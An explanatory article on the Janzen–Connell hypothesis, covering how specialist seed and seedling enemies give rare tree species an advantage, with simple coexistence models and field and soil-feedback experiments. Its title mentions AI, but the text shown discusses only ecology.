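# Janzen–Connell effects: how natural enemies hold down common species, and whether countermeasures could check AI in the same way

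## What did Janzen and Connell propose, and what puzzle were they trying to solve?

A Janzen–Connell effect occurs when seeds or seedlings survive less well near adults of their own species, or where many of their own species crowd together, because natural enemies that specialise on that species build up there. Natural enemies are organisms that harm or kill others, and the important ones for a tree are fungi and other pathogens, plant-eating insects, and the beetles and other animals that eat seeds. Two American ecologists, Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell, independently published much the same idea in 1970 and 1971. Both also argued that these enemies help keep tropical forests rich in tree species, because they hold back any species that becomes common and so leave room for others. Biologists call this the Janzen–Connell hypothesis.

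### The diversity puzzle

The lowland rain forests of eastern Ecuador have the highest diversity of trees on record. Botanists identified more than 1,000 species there in a single plot of 500 by 500 metres, according to *Pathogens, herbivores, and seed predators can increase plant diversity*, from the textbook publisher Macmillan. All these trees need sunlight, water and nutrients, and two processes should reduce the number of species over time.

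One is competition. If the trees of one species leave, on average, 1% more descendants per generation than the rest of the forest, that species can grow from one tree in every thousand to half the forest in about 700 generations, and it will keep spreading after that. The other is chance, which ecologists call drift. Suppose a forest has room for a fixed number of trees, and whenever one dies, the offspring of a randomly chosen tree takes its place. No species has an advantage, but each one's share rises and falls at random with nothing to pull it back, and a species that falls to zero stays there unless seeds arrive from elsewhere. Without such seeds, one species eventually fills the whole forest, and each species' chance of being that one equals its starting share.

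An explanation of the diversity therefore has to include something that helps a species recover when it becomes rare. Differences in how trees use resources are part of the explanation, since a species that thrives in wet hollows will not displace one that thrives on dry ridges. But Comita and Stump (2020), in *Natural Enemies and the Maintenance of Tropical Tree Diversity*, think it unlikely that these differences alone could explain hundreds of species on a few hectares.

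J. B. Gillett had pointed to a different cause in 1962. As Comita and Stump summarise his argument, pest outbreaks would stop any species from becoming too dominant. As a tree species spreads, an insect or fungus that lives only on that species finds more food and travels less far to reach it, so the most common tree should suffer the worst outbreaks. Gillett thought that very specialised pathogens might preserve genetic variety within a species in the same way. He left open where in the forest the damage falls and at what age trees suffer it. Janzen and Connell proposed that enemies do more harm to seeds and seedlings than to adults, and that those closest to their parents are most at risk.

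### Janzen's two curves

Many lowland tropical forests have many tree species, and the adults of each species are sparse and stand far apart. In *Herbivores and the Number of Tree Species in Tropical Forests* (1970), Janzen proposed that all three features result largely from animals that eat seeds and seedlings. His model describes the offspring of a single tree at increasing distances from its trunk.

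It needs two curves. The first, *I*(*r*), gives the number of seeds that land on each square metre at distance *r* from the trunk. Most seeds fall under or near the parent, so this curve drops with distance. The second, *P*(*r*), gives the probability that a seed at that distance escapes its enemies and becomes an established young plant. Close to the parent the enemies find nearly everything, so this curve starts low and rises. Multiplying them gives the density of young plants at each distance:

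*R*(*r*) = *I*(*r*) × *P*(*r*)

Recruitment is the passage of seeds and seedlings into the population of established plants, and the curve *R* shows how it varies with distance from the parent tree. Recruitment is low near the trunk because almost no seeds or seedlings survive there, and low far away because almost no seeds arrive, so it peaks somewhere in between.

In an invented example, 100 seeds per square metre fall at the trunk, and the number drops by about 10% with each further metre. Survival rises from zero at the trunk towards a ceiling of 2%, reaching 1% at 7 metres. At 7 metres, 50 seeds land per square metre and 1% survive, leaving one young plant for every two square metres, the highest density at any distance. At 20 metres, survival is 1.7%, but only 14 seeds land per square metre, so there are fewer than half as many young plants in the same area.

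The density of young plants does not have to peak away from the parent. It rises with distance only where survival increases by a larger percentage per metre than seedfall drops. With the same seedfall as before, but with survival under the parent at half its maximum instead of zero, young plants are densest at the foot of the parent. So enemies can kill half of the seedlings that would otherwise have lived there and still fail to space the trees out. Janzen's argument works only if mortality near the parent is close to total.

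In many of Janzen's own examples, bruchid beetles took virtually every seed in what Terborgh (2020), in *At 50, Janzen–Connell Has Come of Age*, calls the exclusion zone. The beetles' larvae grow inside the seeds and destroy them. John Terborgh has studied one forest, Cocha Cashu in Peru, for decades. His maps of seeds and saplings there show that new saplings of the most common tree establish within 10 metres of its adults, while survival of one uncommon species does not start to rise until about 28 metres away.

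Janzen distinguished two ways enemies could produce the rising curve. Distance-responsive enemies live on or around the adult tree and do not travel far, so they threaten even a lone seed that lands near it. Density-responsive enemies spread quickly wherever seeds or seedlings of their host are crowded. They do the most damage near adults because most seeds fall there, but they would attack a heap of seeds that birds had dropped under a distant roost just as heavily. A researcher can tell the two apart by planting single seeds beside adults and dense clumps far from them.

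Either way, the enemies have to be specialists, which harm only one or a few host species. Rodents and deer are generalists, which harm many. They may eat much of a seed crop, but, as Terborgh notes, they do not make survival depend on distance from the parent tree, because they are not tied to one kind of tree.

Janzen also expected the mechanism to weaken away from the wet tropics. Harsher and less predictable weather would make the enemies less efficient, and a large cohort of seeds or seedlings would occasionally escape them. The mechanism might therefore explain both the diversity of any one site and why rain forests have far more tree species than forests in drier or colder regions.

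### Connell's barnacles and seedlings

Connell came to the subject from studying life on the seashore. He presented his paper at a meeting on population dynamics in the Netherlands in September 1970, and it was published as a chapter of *Dynamics of Populations*, edited by den Boer and Gradwell (1971). He asked under what conditions natural enemies prevent competitive exclusion, the elimination of one species by a better competitor. The idea that they sometimes do was already old. Connell quoted Darwin, who had let a small plot of mown turf grow freely and found that the more vigorous plants killed off nine of its twenty species.

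Connell's first evidence came from barnacles, which compete for space on rocks. At Millport in Scotland, a larger species crowds out a smaller one over most of the shore. Snails eat the larger species, and Connell used cages to keep them away. On the upper shore, crowding killed 39% of the smaller species inside the cages over the summer and 31% outside. The snails made little difference there because they did not attack until the larger barnacles were at least six months old, too late to prevent the crowding. Lower down, where the snails attacked barnacles about a month old, crowding killed 32% inside the cages and 13% outside. On San Juan Island in Washington State, with related species, the snails cut deaths from crowding from 22% to 6% on the upper shore and from 37% to 10% on the lower.

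Connell traced the difference to food supply. On the Pacific coast, barnacle larvae settle over six months of the year, dependably enough to support a snail that specialises on the upper shore. In Scotland they settle in a short burst that almost fails in some years, so a specialist would sometimes starve. He concluded, much as Janzen did, that enemies generally control their prey best where the physical environment is steady.

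Trees needed a different explanation, because they clearly compete for light regardless of their enemies. Connell suggested that enemies might prevent trees from forming single-species groves. A healthy adult tree survives with a large population of its own specialist insects and other enemies, but these kill the seedlings beneath it, which are already weak from the deep shade. He expected that without any enemies, each species in a forest would form groves, and the faster-growing species would spread over the ground that suited them best until fewer species remained in any one place.

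He tested this at Davies Creek in northern Queensland with J. G. Tracey and L. J. Webb. Their maps showed that the smallest seedlings grew in clumps of one species, while larger trees were thoroughly mixed. An index of mixing rose from 0.51 for seedlings up to 10 centimetres high to 0.98 for trees more than 10 centimetres thick. This may be because small saplings died more often near their own species. Between 1965 and 1969, 37.5% of saplings 11 to 19 centimetres high died if their nearest neighbour was of the same species, compared with 18.2% if it was of another. The gap disappeared above 80 centimetres. But these percentages pool all the species, and a species that grows in dense patches and dies quickly anywhere would produce the same pattern without natural enemies.

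The planting experiment avoids that problem because it used one species, a tree of the genus *Planchonella*. The team sowed eight plots of two square metres with 98 seeds each, four under two adjacent *Planchonella* adults and four under adults of other species. They cut the roots around half the plots in each group to remove competition with the adult trees for nutrients. After three years, 238 of 392 had died under their own species (61%) and 107 of 392 under other species (27%). Cutting the roots did not help the seedlings under *Planchonella*, which is evidence against competition for nutrients as the cause, and those seedlings were also grazed much more.

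The experiment involved only two neighbouring adult trees of one species, and nobody removed their enemies. Connell wrote that he knew of no direct experimental test of the enemy explanation. He thought poisons released by a tree against its own kind were a less likely explanation, but he did not rule them out. To support the enemy explanation, he cited Gillett and indirect evidence such as rubber, which failed in plantations in its native Brazil, where disease attacked it heavily, but grew well in Asian plantations, where its enemies were absent.

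Connell disagreed with Janzen about when the thinning near adult trees happens. His team laid 834 seeds of another tree, *Cryptocarya corrugata*, densely on the ground, some under their own species and some under others. Nine months later, three had become living seedlings. Insects had evidently killed nearly all of the seeds everywhere, so neither distance nor density affected survival at the seed stage, whereas Janzen's model assumes that one of them does. Connell concluded that the thinning happens after germination, in the occasional years when a seed crop escapes destruction. Both expected overall survival to be greater far from the parent.

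The pattern does not hold for every tree, even in Queensland, where Connell worked. *Seedling dynamics over thirty-two years in a tropical rain forest tree*, a later study of a *Chrysophyllum* there, reported that natural enemies had little effect on its seeds or seedlings and that death rates showed no trend with distance from adults of the species.

### From one seedling to a whole forest

Two plants are conspecific if they belong to the same species and heterospecific if they belong to different ones. Conspecific negative density dependence, or CNDD, means that an individual does worse when more of its own species are nearby. For survival, Bin and colleagues (2011) define it as an inverse relationship between a plant's survival and the density of its own species around it. Enemies can cause CNDD, but so can competition for water or nutrients, so a census that records only deaths cannot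 establish a Janzen–Connell effect.

Some of the harm from crowding comes from any neighbour, whatever its species. In Connell's plots, 27% of the seedlings died under adults of other species, which is roughly the effect any large tree has on a seedling beneath it. Under adults of their own species, the death rate was 33 percentage points higher. Researchers call this extra harm from neighbours of the same species stabilizing CNDD, and it is the part that matters for diversity.

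Density, the number of individuals in an area, also differs from frequency, a species' share of the community. Fifty trees of one species per hectare is the same density whether the hectare holds 100 trees or 500, but the frequency is 50% in the first case and 10% in the second. Negative frequency dependence means that a species' growth rate falls as its share rises, so it grows faster when rare than when common. This is called the rare-species advantage. In a forest with a closed canopy, the total number of trees changes little, so a species' density and frequency rise together, and writers often switch between the two terms without comment.

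Coexistence theory, much of it developed after Janzen and Connell, adds two terms. A fitness difference is the average competitive advantage of one species over another, like the 1% in the example above, and it drives exclusion. A niche difference is the degree to which species limit themselves more than they limit each other, and it stabilizes coexistence. Two species persist together if the niche difference is large enough to outweigh the fitness difference, a condition that can be stated exactly in the equations for two species. An enemy that specialises on one tree species adds to the niche difference because it makes that species limit itself, but an enemy that harms all tree species equally does not.

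This theory contradicts Connell's idea that the snails let barnacle species coexist by thinning them until they hardly competed. Comita and Stump find the same argument in his account of trees and reject it, because when mortality is high, less competition is enough to exclude a species. Coexistence depends on each species suffering more from its own kind than from others. A similar point came up in the discussion after Connell's talk. P. J. den Boer suggested that specialists were unnecessary, since any insect that drops from a tree will meet that tree's seedlings most often. Connell replied that an insect which ate seedlings in the proportions in which it found them would remove the same fraction of each species, so the extra deaths under *Planchonella* required at least some preference for *Planchonella*.

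All of the field evidence so far concerns the Janzen–Connell effect, which occurs among seeds and seedlings near particular trees. The Janzen–Connell hypothesis is about a whole community, and the effect alone does not establish it. The deaths near adults must reduce the number of adults that a common species eventually has, which they will not do if the enemies kill only seedlings that shade would have killed a year later. The deaths must also fall on the right species, the best competitors. Janzen (1973), in *Comments on Host-Specificity of Tropical Herbivores and its Relevance to Species Richness*, made this condition central to his working hypothesis, in which plant-eaters keep those species from becoming common enough to eliminate others of the same life form. Finally, the resulting advantage of rarity must offset the fitness differences among hundreds of species at once.

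Terborgh, who supports the hypothesis, calls the move from one tree to the whole forest a "huge intuitive leap" and says it is the main reason ecologists doubted the idea for so long. He believes recent work has closed the gap, but other ecologists disagree. Comita and Stump say a true test would require removing all the natural enemies from a forest, over a large enough area and for long enough to see whether its tree diversity declined. Because that is hardly practical, most researchers have tested the assumptions one at a time, such as whether the enemies are specialists or whether they attack near adult trees, and have taken for granted that the local effects add up to coexistence.

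## How does an enemy that follows abundance give rare species an advantage?

A model with only two species shows that deaths near individual trees can protect rare species across a forest only if enemies do more harm to each member of a species as that species spreads. Suppose a beetle kills 10% of a tree species' seeds whether the forest holds ten of those trees or ten thousand. The beetle destroys far more seeds when there are ten thousand trees, but it lowers the species' growth rate by the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't hold the species back more as it spreads or less as it declines.

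### How harm concentrates on a common host

Breeding can concentrate harm on common species. An insect that feeds on one tree species leaves more surviving young where that tree is plentiful, so its numbers rise as the tree spreads and fall as the tree becomes scarce. The ecologist Peter Chesson treats this as a kind of competition, because more trees support more insects, which then harm those trees or their neighbours. The trees hold each other back much as they would by using up the same water. Ecologists call this apparent competition, and Chesson's *Species Competition and Predation* (2013) applies the term to harm within one species as well as between species.

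Disease can concentrate on a common host faster than insects can, because it spreads from plant to plant. An outbreak grows if each infected seedling infects more than one other before it dies, and fades if it infects fewer. Suppose a fungus spreads spores up to one metre from a dying seedling and infects a tenth of the susceptible seedlings they reach. With 20 susceptible seedlings in range, each infection leads to two more. With five, it leads to an average of half an infection, and the outbreak dies out. Seedlings of species that the fungus cannot infect don't help it spread, so a rare species may be fairly safe even in a crowded patch of forest.

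Predators can also change their behaviour while their numbers stay the same. Suppose a bird eats 100 insects from a population of 900 brown ones and 100 green ones. If it eats them in proportion to how often it meets them, it takes 90 brown and 10 green, which is 10% of each, and neither colour gains. If practice has made it better at spotting brown insects, it might eat 98 brown and 2 green, which is about 11% of the common colour and 2% of the rare one.

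*Plant coexistence mediated by adaptive foraging preferences of exploiters or mutualists* (2019) models two competing plants whose enemies adjust their preferences. Without enemies, plant 1 drives out plant 2. Adding enemies can let both plants persist, and in some cases plant 1 keeps declining and plant 2 keeps increasing as the enemies become more numerous. With many enemies, neither plant can survive alone but the two can survive together, presumably because each draws some attacks away from the other.

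Some enemies do not follow abundance. Chesson lists predators that range much more widely than their prey, live much longer, or depend mainly on other food. Such predators may kill a large share of a species every year and still be no more dangerous to it when it becomes more common.

### Two hosts, each with its own enemy

Take two tree species with abundances *N*₁ and *N*₂. When both are scarce and have no enemies, their populations grow at rates *r*₁ and *r*₂ per tree. All the trees use the same light, water and nutrients, so each tree lowers the growth rate of both species by the same amount, α. Each species also has a specialist enemy, with abundance *P*₁ or *P*₂, and each enemy lowers its host's growth rate by *a*, the attack rate. The growth rate of species 1 is then

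(1/*N*₁) d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁ − α(*N*₁ + *N*₂) − *aP*₁

The enemy grows by attacking its host:

(1/*P*₁) d*P*₁/d*t* = *eaN*₁ − *qP*₁

Here *e* is the rate at which attacks turn into new enemies, and *q* measures how much crowded enemies hinder each other, for example by fighting over the same leaves. Species 2 and its enemy follow the same equations with the subscripts changed.

Insects and fungi breed much faster than trees. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the enemy reaches the level its host can support before the number of trees has changed much. Its growth is zero at that level, so *P*₁ = *eaN*₁/*q*. The harm to species 1, *aP*₁, is then *bN*₁, where

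*b* = *ea*²/*q*

The attack rate is squared because attacks both harm the host and feed the enemy, so doubling the attack rate makes *b* four times as large. Putting *bN*₁ into the first equation gives

(1/*N*₁) d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁ − (α + *b*)*N*₁ − α*N*₂

The result is a Lotka–Volterra equation, the standard description of two competing species, without a separate enemy population. Species 1 limits its own growth with strength α + *b*, and species 2 limits species 1's growth with strength α. Chesson warns that equations representing enemies this way apply to long-term outcomes such as recovery or extinction, not to short-term predictions.

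To find out whether the species coexist, suppose that species 1 has the forest to itself and a few trees of species 2 arrive. Alone, species 1 settles where its growth is zero, at *r*₁/(α + *b*). Species 2 is too scarce to crowd itself or to support enemies, so it grows at

*r*₂ − α*r*₁/(α + *b*)

This is positive if *r*₂/*r*₁ is greater than α/(α + *b*). Repeating the calculation with a few trees of species 1 in a forest of species 2 gives an upper limit. Both species can recover from rarity if

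ρ < *r*₂/*r*₁ < 1/ρ, where ρ = α/(α + *b*)

ρ is the niche overlap, the opposite of the niche difference. Without enemies, *b* is zero and ρ is 1, so the species with the higher growth rate always wins. The ratio *r*₂/*r*₁ is the fitness ratio in this model because crowding and enemies affect both species equally strongly. Specialist enemies lower ρ, and the lower it is, the larger the fitness difference the two species can have and still coexist.

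If α = 1 and *b* = 0.25, then ρ = 0.8. Suppose species 1 has a growth rate of 1 and species 2 a growth rate of 0.9. Without enemies, species 1 settles at an abundance of 1, and species 2 then shrinks at a rate of 0.1 to extinction. With enemies, species 1 alone settles at 0.8, so a few trees of species 2 can increase at a rate of 0.1. The two species end up at abundances of about 0.62 and 0.22.

At those abundances, competition lowers both growth rates by 0.84. Enemies lower the growth rate of species 1 by another 0.16 and that of species 2 by another 0.06. The difference, 0.10, equals species 1's original advantage. A better competitor can therefore still be more common, but it stops spreading once the extra harm from its enemies equals its advantage.

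If species 2 has a growth rate of 0.75 instead, it dies out. Species 1 alone still settles at 0.8, and species 2 shrinks at a rate of 0.05 even with no enemies left. Rarity can at most free a species from its enemies, and here that benefit is too small to offset species 2's slower growth.

A species' invasion growth rate is its long-term growth rate when it is rare and its competitors are established (Johnson and Hastings 2022, *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*). The test for coexistence used here requires every species to have a positive invasion growth rate. It works for these two-species equations but can fail in other models. A species that needs some minimum number of individuals to reproduce may persist once established even though it cannot increase from a handful, and a species that increases at first may be driven out later. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues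 (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, add that positive invasion growth rates do not guarantee coexistence, especially in communities with many species.

### Enemies that attack both hosts

Now suppose each enemy also attacks the other species, at a fraction *h* of the rate at which it attacks its main host. The enemy of species 1 now feeds on both and settles at (*ea*/*q*)(*N*₁ + *hN*₂). Species 1 suffers from both enemies, and the total harm to it is

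*b*(1 + *h*²)*N*₁ + 2*bhN*₂

Adding competition gives the new niche overlap:

ρ = (α + 2*bh*) / (α + *b*(1 + *h*²))

The table keeps α = 1 and *b* = 0.25. Since species 1 has a growth rate of 1, species 2 must have a growth rate above ρ to persist if it is the weaker competitor.

| Attack on the other species (*h*) | How strongly each species limits itself | How strongly it limits the other | Niche overlap (ρ) |
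|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

If each enemy also attacks the other species at a fraction *h* of full strength, a species with a growth rate of 0.9 is lost once *h* exceeds about 0.29. At *h* = 1, both enemies are complete generalists. They still respond to abundance and do more total harm than the specialists did, but they harm both species equally, so the stronger competitor wins as if there were no enemies.

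The benefit shrinks quickly as enemies become less specialised, because the gap between how strongly a species limits itself and how strongly it limits the other is *b*(1 − *h*)². When *h* is one half, only a quarter of the original gap remains. The factor (1 − *h*) is squared because less specialised enemies both feed on the second species and harm it. If they do either equally to both species, the benefit disappears entirely. Two fungi that multiply equally well on both trees do nothing for coexistence, even if each kills only one of them. Fungi that each multiply on only one tree also do nothing for coexistence if their spores kill the seedlings of both equally.

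Enemies that attack a second species also have more food, so the trees suffer more harm overall, but this extra harm is not why ρ rises. If each enemy splits its original attack rate, two-thirds on its main host and one-third on the other species, ρ is about 0.98, which is worse for the weaker species than the 0.95 in the table. Comita and Stump report that in models of larger communities, too, more specialised enemies promote diversity more for a given amount of harm.

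Comita and Stump note that many fungi and insects can attack several hosts but seriously damage only some, and that such enemies can still contribute to diversity. In the two-species model, they do so only if they also multiply more on the host they damage most. Enemies that specialise on a genus or family also help, but less than those that specialise on a species. A rare tree with many close relatives nearby may lose a large share of its seedlings to enemies that live mainly on those relatives, so being rare protects it less.

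Enemies that follow abundance can also put a rare species at a disadvantage. Suppose each enemy breeds only on its own host but does twice as much harm to the other species as to its host. With the same numbers, each species limits itself by 1.25 and the other by 1.5, and ρ is 1.2. If the species have equal growth rates, whichever is common first keeps the other out.

Shared enemies can also end coexistence that depends on something else. Suppose the two species have no specialist enemies but use partly different resources, so that each limits itself by 1.25 and the other by 1. A species with a growth rate of 0.82 persists beside one with a growth rate of 1. If a generalist enemy then builds up equally on both and adds 0.5 to each of these limits, the niche overlap rises from 0.8 to about 0.86 and the weaker species dies out. Chesson draws the same conclusion about predators that do not select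 between their prey.

### When the enemies are not equally harmful

Two tree species that compete for the same resources in the same way can coexist when an enemy specialises on only one of them. Clark and colleagues describe an older result that, in a large class of models, the number of species in a stable equilibrium cannot exceed the number of factors limiting them, which can include predators as well as resources. Competition alone gives the two species one shared factor, and an enemy that specialises on one of them adds a second.

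The enemy has to specialise on the stronger competitor, a condition Janzen emphasised in 1973. If only species 1 has an enemy, with *b* = 0.25 as before, species 2 persists at a growth rate of 0.9 and becomes the more common of the two, at an abundance of 0.5 compared with 0.4. If only species 2 has an enemy, it dies out, just as it would with no enemies.

Coexistence can also fail when both species have specialist enemies. Suppose the enemies of species 1 do little harm, with *b* = 0.1, and those of species 2 do a lot, with *b* = 0.5. The average is higher than in the original example, but species 1 alone now settles at about 0.91, which is too abundant for species 2, with its growth rate of 0.9, to increase. The enemies of species 2 make no difference, because a very rare species in this model has almost no enemies. A forest can therefore lose species even when every species suffers among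 its own kind. Comita and Stump describe this as a weakening of the rare-species advantage, because a rare species benefits from having few enemies, but a common one that tolerates its enemies also does well.

### Why less competition is not enough

Macmillan's biology textbook also includes Connell's idea that enemies protect diversity by keeping competition weak. In its account, predators can keep their prey too few to run short of resources, so species with similar needs do not exclude each other. Chesson traces this intuitive idea to a failure to distinguish competition between species from competition within them.

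Chesson and Huntly (1997), in *The roles of harsh and fluctuating conditions*, pointed out that the argument leaves out a harm of high mortality. The deaths weaken competition, but they also lower each species' growth rate directly, so the species is less able to withstand the competition that remains.

In the original example, species 1 and 2 have specialist enemies and growth rates of 1 and 0.9, and they coexist. If storms then kill trees of both species at a constant rate of 0.6, however many there are, the growth rates fall to 0.4 and 0.3. Species 1 alone would settle at an abundance of 0.32 instead of 0.8, so a few trees of species 2 would face 60% less competition. But the growth rate of species 2 has fallen by two-thirds, so the species still declines at a rate of 0.02. The equal death rate took a larger share of the smaller growth rate, which lowered the fitness ratio from 0.9 to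 0.75.

Extra deaths can help a weaker competitor survive if they fall mainly on the stronger one. A species with a growth rate of 0.75 could not survive beside one with a growth rate of 1, but it can if extra deaths lower the stronger species' growth rate by about 0.06 to 0.40. Below that range the weaker species still dies out, and above it the stronger species does. Ecologists call this the intermediate predation prediction. It explains Connell's barnacles better than reduced crowding does, since his snails ate the stronger competitor.

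Even so, Chesson points out that selective deaths at a constant rate can only bring the species closer to equal fitness. Each species also needs an advantage when it is rare, which in this example comes from the specialist enemies. Without that advantage, two species with equal fitness would rise and fall in number at random.

The same point holds when the model has no competition at all. If α is zero, trees never run short of light or water, and only enemies limit their numbers. Specialist enemies then give a niche overlap of zero, and the two species coexist whatever their growth rates. Fully shared enemies give a niche overlap of 1, and the species with the higher growth rate drives out the other by supporting more enemies than its rival can withstand. *The interaction between predation and competition* (Chesson and Kuang, 2008) concludes more generally, from a model with resources, prey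 and predators, that competition and predation are equally able to limit or promote diversity. Contrary to what the textbook argument assumes, species that no longer compete for resources may still exclude each other through a shared enemy.

Connell's field evidence, the extra deaths under adults of the same species, does not depend on his reasoning about competition.

### Do the enemies have to stay near the parent tree?

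In the two-species model, specialist enemies give rare species an advantage even though the model does not specify where any tree stands or how far a seed falls. Janzen's proposal, by contrast, was mainly about distance from the parent tree.

Stump and Chesson (2015), in *Distance-responsive predation is not necessary for the Janzen–Connell hypothesis*, used a site-occupancy model, which tracks which species holds each site in a forest, to compare specialist enemies that stay near adult trees with those that do not. In the model, the enemies that stay near adults maintained diversity less well. Specialists help a rare species because they become rare along with it, but a seedling under its parent is still close to a tree that carries its enemies, however few such trees the forest contains.

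In an invented example, enemies kill 40% of the seedlings that grow close to an adult of their own species and none of the others. A species holds half the sites in the forest, and 80% of its seeds stay near their parent while the other 20% scatter at random. Half of the scattered seeds also land near an adult of the species, so the enemies kill 36% of its seedlings. If the species becomes very rare, almost all the scattered seeds escape, but those near the parent do not, so deaths fall only to 32%. If 80% of the seeds scatter instead, becoming rare helps the species much more, cutting deaths from 24% to 8%.

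Now suppose the enemies spread evenly through the forest and kill 36% of the seedlings when the species holds half the sites. As the species becomes rare, so do its enemies, and seedling deaths fall towards zero everywhere. No tree has a zone of high mortality around it, but the rare-species advantage is nine times as large as when most seeds stayed near their parent. A researcher who compared seedlings near and far from adults in this forest would find no Janzen–Connell effect.

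An influential 2005 study reached the opposite conclusion, that harm concentrated near adults maintains diversity better. Comita and Stump attribute the difference to another feature of its model that also promoted diversity. When later work accounted for that feature, harm concentrated near adults was less effective. The result could also depend on how the harm accumulates. *The functional form of specialised predation* distinguishes models in which the risk to a seed depends only on the nearest adult from models in which each additional adult nearby increases it.

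Limited seed dispersal also changes which species do best. In the model that ignores location, a rare species' susceptibility to its own enemies does not affect its chance of recovery. When seeds fall near their parents, high susceptibility makes recovery harder, because even the last few trees of the species lose many of their seedlings. Species whose seeds travel less far are also at a disadvantage. According to Comita and Stump, the two effects can cancel out if the species with poor dispersal are also the ones that tolerate their enemies best. They also cite evidence that birds may carry the seeds of rarer species farther, which would strengthen the advantage of rarity.

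These results weaken the case for testing the hypothesis by looking for Janzen's curve, in which recruitment peaks some way from the parent. Stump and Chesson show that if species thrive in different habitats, recruitment can be highest right beside adults of the same species, because the adults are standing in suitable places. In this model, the enemies near those adults still promote coexistence as much as they would without the habitat differences, and the effects of enemies and habitat add together.

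Comparing common species with rare ones does not solve the problem either. Many rare species are not recovering in number. They may be rare because they compete poorly or suffer badly from disease, and their seedlings may survive no better than those of a common tree even if rarity gives them an advantage. Comita and Stump conclude that a field test has to follow how seedling survival in a single species changes as that species becomes more or less common.

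## What happens to seeds and seedlings when enemies are present or removed?

In many experiments, soil microbes make seedlings grow more slowly or die more often near adults of their own species. In several, the difference disappeared when researchers sterilised the soil. Insects and mammals also kill many seeds and seedlings, but there is less evidence that those deaths favour rare species.

### Disease around the parent tree

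Damping-off is a disease in which soil microbes kill seeds before the shoot appears, or seedlings soon afterwards. In the early 1980s the ecologist Carol Augspurger followed seedlings around their parent trees in Panama. She and Colleen Kelly also tested how distance from the parent, crowding and light affected deaths from disease. Disease did more damage near the parents and less in bright light. Comita and Stump add that species able to grow in shade were less susceptible than species that need sun. A plant in deep shade cannot easily replace lost tissue, so it benefits more from strong defenses.

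Some diseased seedlings near a parent tree might have died even without the disease, so researchers in Indiana tested its effect on black cherry, a common tree of eastern North America. Over three years, the average distance between surviving seedlings and their parents increased, as it would if those closest to the parents were dying fastest. The researchers then collected soil from within 5 metres of black cherry trees and from 25 to 30 metres away, sterilised some of each, and grew black cherry seedlings in all of it. Sterilising improved survival in the soil from under the trees but made no difference in the distant soil. This suggests that the improvement did not come from nutrients that heating can release, since those should have helped seedlings in both soils.

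The researchers isolated *Pythium* from the roots of dying seedlings. *Pythium* is a genus of oomycetes, which look and live like fungi but are not closely related to them. Healthy seedlings that the researchers infected with it had 65% lower survival than uninfected ones. In *Soil feedback and pathogen activity in Prunus serotina throughout its native range*, Reinhart, Royo and colleagues (2005) combined laboratory and field experiments from across the eastern United States and concluded that oomycetes reduce the survival of black cherry seedlings throughout the tree's native range.

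These experiments did not test one condition for a rare-species advantage. They compared black cherry seedlings only with each other, so they could not show whether the soil under a black cherry is worse for black cherry seedlings than for maple or oak seedlings.

### Is the harm specific to the tree's own species?

To find out, researchers grow seedlings of several species in soil from under each of those species. For two species A and B, let *G*(A, B) be the growth of seedlings of A in soil from under adults of B. Ecologists then calculate the plant–soil feedback:

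*F* = *G*(A, A) + *G*(B, B) − *G*(A, B) − *G*(B, A)

If *F* is negative, the two species do worse, on average, in their own soil than in each other's. Suppose seedlings of A reach 8 grams in soil from under A and 10 grams in soil from under B, and seedlings of B reach 9 grams in A's soil and 8 grams in their own. Then *F* is 8 + 8 − 10 − 9, or −3. If the soil under A is just less fertile, and both species reach 8 grams there and 10 grams in soil from under B, *F* is zero. The calculation removes differences in fertility that affect both species alike.

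Mangan, Schnitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Negative plant–soil feedback predicts tree-species relative abundance in a tropical forest*, used this method on Barro Colorado Island, a forested research site in the Panama Canal. They chose six shade-tolerant species, the most common of which had roughly a hundred times as many adults as the rarest. They grew each seedling in its own pot, in the same sterilised mixture of soil and sand, and added soil from under an adult tree of the same species or another. The added soil made up 6% of the volume, enough to introduce the microbes but too little to change the nutrients much. In some pots, the added soil was sterilised as well.

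After five months, feedback was negative on average and significantly negative for four of the six species. Which tree the soil came from mattered with live doses but not with sterile ones, so living organisms in the soil caused the difference.

The team repeated the comparison in a mainland forest next to the island, using five species, three of them the same as before. They planted 1,270 seedlings in plots under adults of each species, with all five species in every plot. After six months 945 seedlings (74%) were alive, and the survivors of all five species showed significant negative feedback in growth. Animals had caused most of the deaths by uprooting seedlings or cutting their stems soon after planting, and seedlings under their own species were no more likely to die this way. But slower-growing seedlings were more likely to die in the following dry season, and by 16 months the feedback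 was appearing in survival as well.

In the forest, leaf damage from insects and disease explained 14% of the feedback on average, and at most 28%, in a species with a leaf fungus. Mangan and colleagues attributed most of the rest to organisms in the soil, but they did not sterilise the forest soil, so this conclusion rests partly on the shade-house result. Adult trees could cause some of the remainder if their roots take up more of what their own seedlings need. Oomycetes, which caused the deaths in black cherry, do not seem to be responsible in Panama, according to the title of a later conference abstract by the same group, Mangan, Schnitzer and colleagues (2011), *Oomycetes do not drive negative plant-soil feedback in a tropical forest*.

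In both experiments, the species with the strongest feedback were the rarest as adults. This is consistent with a mechanism that holds down common species, because in the two-species model a species that suffers more from its own enemies stops increasing at a lower abundance. An independent census of 180 species on the island found a similar pattern.

The evidence for this link is weaker than the correlations suggest. Differences in feedback accounted for 63% of the variation in abundance on the island and 87% on the mainland, but those figures were based on only six and five species, respectively. *Globally, plant‐soil feedbacks are weak predictors of plant abundance* combined 22 experiments, from tropical forests to dry grasslands, and found average correlations of only 0.12 to 0.32, so feedback accounted for at most about a tenth of the variation. There was no significant link among herbaceous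 plants.

Rarity could cause susceptibility as well as result from it. Comita and Stump report that Marden and colleagues (2017) studied six of the Panamanian species and found that the rarer ones had less variety in the genes that help plants resist disease. A small population loses such variety by chance. Its seedlings are then more alike in what can infect them, so a disease spreads more easily among them and keeps the population small.

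### Enemies or competition?

Besides specialist enemies, Comita and Stump list four other things that can help or harm seedlings near others of their species. Trees of the same species may compete for the same resources, and some release chemicals that harm seedlings. Fungi on an adult's roots may help its offspring, and the adult may be growing in a place that suits the species. The last two would hide the harm done by enemies. A planting experiment that only counts survivors measures the combined effect of all five.

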